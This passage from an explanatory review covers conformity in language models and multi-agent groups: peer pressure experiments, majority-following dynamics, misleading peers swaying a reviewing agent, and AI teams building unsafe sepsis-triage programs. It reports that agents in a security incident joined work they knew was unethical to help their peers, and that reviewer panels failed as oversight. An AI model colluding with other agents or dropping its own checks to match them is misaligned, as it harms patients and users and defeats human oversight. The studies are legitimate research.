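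Bito and colleagues also examined the inside of one model and found that the public ballot and the better-informed peers changed its early processing in different ways. They present this finding as preliminary. Any two sentences about different things would probably change early processing in different ways, whatever kind of influence was involved.

Models' training data also includes accounts of Asch's experiments. A model shown several participants who agree on an obviously wrong answer may recognise the experiment and imitate its subjects, or it may treat the prompt as a test of independence and resist. Science questions and missing words disguise the experiment better than lines do, but the participants are still unanimous. Researchers could check for this by giving a model the same task with and without naming Asch's experiment, or by replacing the lines with unfamiliar material. None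 of the studies above compared prompts that did and didn't name the experiment, so they can't separate a general tendency to conform from knowledge of how subjects are supposed to behave.

### Written reasoning and the cost of resistance

The simplest remedy is to have the model write out its reasoning before it answers. In Soffer's experiment, this cut conformity to unlabelled peers from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the differences between own-group and outsider peers.

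But a model that ignores wrong peers may also ignore right ones. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured both. Four small open models answered a question, saw the answers of six peers, and answered again:

| Model | Gave up a correct answer when all peers were wrong | Corrected a wrong answer when all peers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
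| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| All four | 62.9% | 51.5% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. Gemma-2-9B was by far the hardest to mislead, but it also kept almost all of its mistakes when six peers gave the right answer.

Written reasoning involved the same trade-off. When peers were wrong, it cut the share of correct answers that models abandoned from 64% to 37%, but it made models less likely to accept a correction. Asking models to reconsider at the end also led them to abandon fewer correct answers, but when peers were right, they corrected only 33% of their mistakes instead of 53%. Whether either method improves overall accuracy depends on how often the peers are right.

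The paper's title overstates its evidence. Qu and colleagues compared unanimous peers with a split group, in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Relative to the split group, unanimously wrong peers raised the rate at which models abandoned correct answers by 47 points, while unanimously right peers raised the rate at which models corrected wrong answers by only 19. But the split group already favoured the right answer by three votes to one over each wrong answer, so unanimously right peers had less room to raise the correction rate. The questions that a model first got wrong were also probably harder, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge.

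### Why the rates can't be ranked against Asch's

Soffer and colleagues compare their models' conformity with the 32% rate in Asch's 1951 experiment and conclude that models conform less than people, except on tasks the models struggle with. But Asch's subjects almost never misjudged the lines when alone, while the models answered a mixture of easy and hard questions, so their average conformity depends on that mixture.

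The set-up may matter even more than the questions. Soffer and colleagues and Qu and colleagues both tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions that included science and logic puzzles. Soffer and colleagues asked the question afresh, without showing the model its earlier answer, and it followed seven wrong peers at most 17% of the time, much less often than Asch's students did. Qu and colleagues kept the first answer in view and asked the model to answer again, and it gave way to six wrong peers 95.5% of the time. Being asked twice was not enough alone to cause this, because the model gave up only 4% of its correct answers when the group was split.

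## Groups of agents that interact, and reviewers who depend on them

Unlike scripted peers, live AI agents can change their answers, and each agent's answer is part of what the next one reads. A small lean toward one answer can therefore grow until nearly all of them agree, even if no single agent follows the group strongly.

Suppose 50 agents choose between two equally good options, A and B, and 30 of them start with A. In each round, every agent sees how the group divided in the previous round and chooses again. An agent that moderately favours the majority might pick A 69% of the time when it sees a 60–40 split. In the next round the agents see a 69–31 split, which pulls them further. With weaker followers, the same lead fades away:

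| Average share choosing A | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate followers | 60% | 69% | 82% | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| Weak followers | 60% | 55% | 52% | 51% | 51% | 50% |

### Majority-following and group size

The example is invented, but it uses a formula that De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, fitted to the behaviour of real models. (The journal Science Advances published the study in 2026.) Let *m* be A's lead, the share of agents choosing A minus the share choosing B, so that a 60–40 split gives *m* = 0.2. The probability that an agent picks A is then

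P = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. The new lead is on average tanh(β*m*), which for small leads is about β times the old one. A lead therefore grows if β is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The table uses β = 2 and β = 0.5.

In the simulations, one randomly chosen agent updated its opinion at a time, after seeing a list of all the other agents' current opinions. The options were arbitrary, and each agent updated about ten times. With 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

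For most models, β fell as the group grew. Larger groups also need a higher β to become fully unanimous, so above a certain size they practically never do. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, and found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 1,000, the largest group they tried. These models date from 2024, and the more capable ones could agree in larger groups, so the limits for current models are probably higher. De Marzo and colleagues describe agreement in the larger groups as "beyond human scale" because people can maintain only about 200 personal relationships, but they did not give people the same task.

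### When the group overrides its members' preferences

Agents usually prefer one option. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) adds this preference to the formula as a bias *h*, giving P = ½[tanh(β(*m* + *h*)) + 1]. A bias of 0.2 towards A has the same effect as an extra 20-point lead for A. With β = 2, an agent with this bias picks A 69% of the time when the group is evenly split. But if everyone starts with B, the formula predicts that the majority will outweigh the agents' preference for A and the group will settle at about 94% for B.

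The team fitted this formula to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, mostly political, again in groups of 50. When Gemma 3 27B agents started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always settled on the first. When 70% started with the second, some runs settled on it, and when 90% started with it, virtually all runs did. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, agents using the same model settled on renewables from every starting point.

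Groups of Gemma agents could get stuck on the side they would not otherwise have chosen for more than 60% of the pairs. The figure was about 60% for a small Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini. Temporary pressure could cause this. On the gender question, the experimenters added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after the experimenters removed those agents. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

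"Misalignment" is a strong word for these results, because it means here that a group settles on the opposite opinion to the one it would have reached from an even split, and the pairs of opinions include cats against dogs. The set-up also favours conformity. The agents had no memory, did not know their own previous opinion and gave no arguments, so they had only the list of opinions and the model's built-in preference to go on. The Gemini and GPT models ran with reasoning switched off or at its minimum, and written reasoning roughly halved conformity to scripted peers in Soffer's experiment. The result shows that a group can choose against the preference measured in a single agent, but the percentages may not carry over to agents that argue and reason.

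### Agents that see only their partners

In both of these studies, every agent saw the whole group. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) instead studied agents that met in random pairs. At each meeting, both agents picked one of two words and gained points if they matched. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters. The researchers used four models and eleven pairs of words. To simulate large populations with less computation, they recorded how likely a model was to pick each word after every possible history, then drew choices from those probabilities.

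In this game, larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", yet 60% of groups of three settled on "African", as did 72% of groups of ten, 98% of groups of 100 and all groups of 1,000. Random fluctuations decide the outcome in many small groups but average out in large ones, where a slight tendency in how agents respond to their recent encounters determines the result. Groups sometimes reversed their members' preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

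Flint and colleagues found that larger groups are more certain to settle on one particular word, while De Marzo's team found that groups stop agreeing once they grow large enough. The two results are compatible because the amount of information each agent sees about the group in Flint's study does not increase with group size. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so no group size is safe in general. Flint's agents earned points for matching, so their agreement was success at the game rather than a factual mistake.

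### What the simulations leave out, and some evidence from outside them

None of these simulations has a correct answer that an agent could check. All the agents in a group run on the same model, and any agent can meet or see any other. Members of real teams have different roles, tools and documents, and one agent with good evidence might stop a false consensus. When Flint's team had agents briefly justify their choices, group size still mattered.

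There is a little evidence from outside the laboratory. In June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left notes for one another on a small public wiki, and De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed the edits in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. If two in ten recent usernames contained the word "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it as well. Agents chose pages and wording in much the same way. This proportional copying is weaker than the majority-following in the simulations, because it does not by itself enlarge a lead. Different pages of the wiki developed different conventions. The edit record doesn't show what each agent read, and the choice of username had few consequences.

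Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe stronger group norms among agents in a security incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face. The researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents adopted shared conventions and coordination rules, and that many joined work they recognised as unethical, partly because they were inclined to help their "peers".

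### One agent that decides after hearing its peers

The closest test of a machine reviewer comes from Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. One agent read the answers and short arguments of five peers and then gave a final answer. Some peers answered honestly. The others had instructions to argue persuasively for one particular wrong option. In the main experiment, all six agents ran on the same model. These are GPT-4o's accuracy rates on two of the tasks:

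| Misleading peers | No peers at all | 0 of 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering questions | 46.8% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 47.8% | 41.2% | 29.3% | 19.5% |
| Gender questions whose answer is in the text | 93.3% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 91.0% | 65.9% | 49.7% | 38.8% |

Honest peers improved GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions, and it still did slightly better than alone when two of the five peers were misleading. Its accuracy fell sharply once most of the peers were misleading. o4-mini, a reasoning model, followed the same pattern. On gender questions where the correct response was that the answer could not be determined from the text, its accuracy fell from 97% with honest peers to 21% with five misleading ones.

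Accuracy was also lower when the misleading peers were more capable. On a set of difficult exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 30% when three peers running on the same model misled it and 23% when the peers ran on the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The 14B model scored 37% with smaller peers and 31% with peers of its own size.

A single misleading peer had more influence when it wrote more. As its argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell by about 10 points on social-bias questions whose answer was in the text, but barely fell on those where the text left the answer open. Ko and colleagues attribute the drop to length, but three paragraphs can also contain more reasons than one sentence. Style had less consistent effects. Appeals to credibility or logic made three misleading peers more influential on the 14B model on exam questions, but had little effect on the 7B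 model, whose accuracy sometimes rose.

The instructions probably made the agent more deferential. It had to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" without explaining its reasons, and in some versions it had to combine everyone's input into one conclusion. A reviewer told to check the work itself might defer less. The experiment is therefore a better guide to agents that summarise a panel than to reviewers in general.

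### When agreement is evidence

The earlier example of seven agreeing peers assumed that they judged independently. If they did not, the same answers can justify a different verdict. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that a piece of code is safe to release, so the odds that it is unsafe are 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Three advisers, each right 70% of the time, then all say that it is unsafe. Each adviser is 0.7/0.3 = 7/3 times as likely to call the code unsafe when it is unsafe as when it is safe.

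If the advisers' errors are independent, each of them multiplies the odds by 7/3:

1/4 × (7/3)³ ≈ 3.18, which is a probability of 3.18/4.18 ≈ 76%.

If the advisers are effectively copies of one another, the second and third add nothing:

1/4 × 7/3 ≈ 0.58, which is a probability of 0.58/1.58 ≈ 37%.

So the reviewer should switch in the first case and keep its verdict in the second. Because it receives the same three answers in both cases, it has to know where they came from. Advisers that share a model or a source document tend to make the same mistakes, and advisers that have read one another's answers may be repeating them. In the example at the start of this section, the 49 or so agents that end up choosing A provide no more evidence than the original 30–20 split, because no agent examined anything new after that split.

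This also affects how to interpret Ko's results. The exam questions had ten options, so peers making independent mistakes would rarely all choose the same wrong one, and agreement among several peers would normally be good evidence for an answer. The deciding agent could not have known that the experimenters had told the peers which option to defend.

### Collecting verdicts first

One safeguard is to have each reviewer record a verdict before seeing anyone else's. This would stop early answers from spreading and preserve disagreements that discussion might erase. But it would not make the reviewers independent, since copies of one model can make the same mistake without seeing each other's answers.

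None of the studies in this section tested this by comparing a panel whose members voted before seeing one another's answers with one whose members voted afterwards. Ko's figures for an agent without peers come closest, because they show how accurate the agent is before peers can mislead it. GPT-4o answered 93% of the gender questions in the table correctly when alone and 39% after hearing five misleading peers.

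It probably matters whether reviewers can revise their first verdicts. Deutsch and Gerard's subjects mostly kept answers they had written down first, but Qu's models and people facing unanimous AI advisers often changed theirs. It might be safer to count the first verdicts as votes and record later changes separately, so that reviewers can still correct one another without hiding the original disagreement.

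### When nobody thinks the problem is theirs

Agents can also fail as a group without changing their minds. In diffusion of responsibility, each member leaves a problem to someone else. A conforming reviewer sees a fault and then accepts the others' view that there is none, whereas a reviewer who thinks safety is someone else's job may never look for faults, or may find one and do nothing.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. In each comparison, all the agents ran on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. Meeting both requirements was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview,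 the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

Conformity is an unlikely explanation, because the programmers in these teams could not message one another. The teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it endangered patients, and to try to fix it when they did. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, averaged over the models. They explained much less of the gap in a second task, building a news recommender. The experimenters also did not assign the behaviours at random, so this analysis can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

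Adding reviewers did not reliably help, whether the programmers reviewed one another, the manager reviewed everyone or each programmer had a dedicated reviewer. This was true even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.

Teams did best when one programmer was the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work. On sepsis, this combination brought teams back to roughly the safety level of single agents. On the recommender, it brought teams to within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind. The lead seems to have helped by ensuring that someone tested and fixed the whole program. The specification hardly changed how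 often teams tested the whole program, but Srinivasan and colleagues think it made agents more cautious in their own parts.
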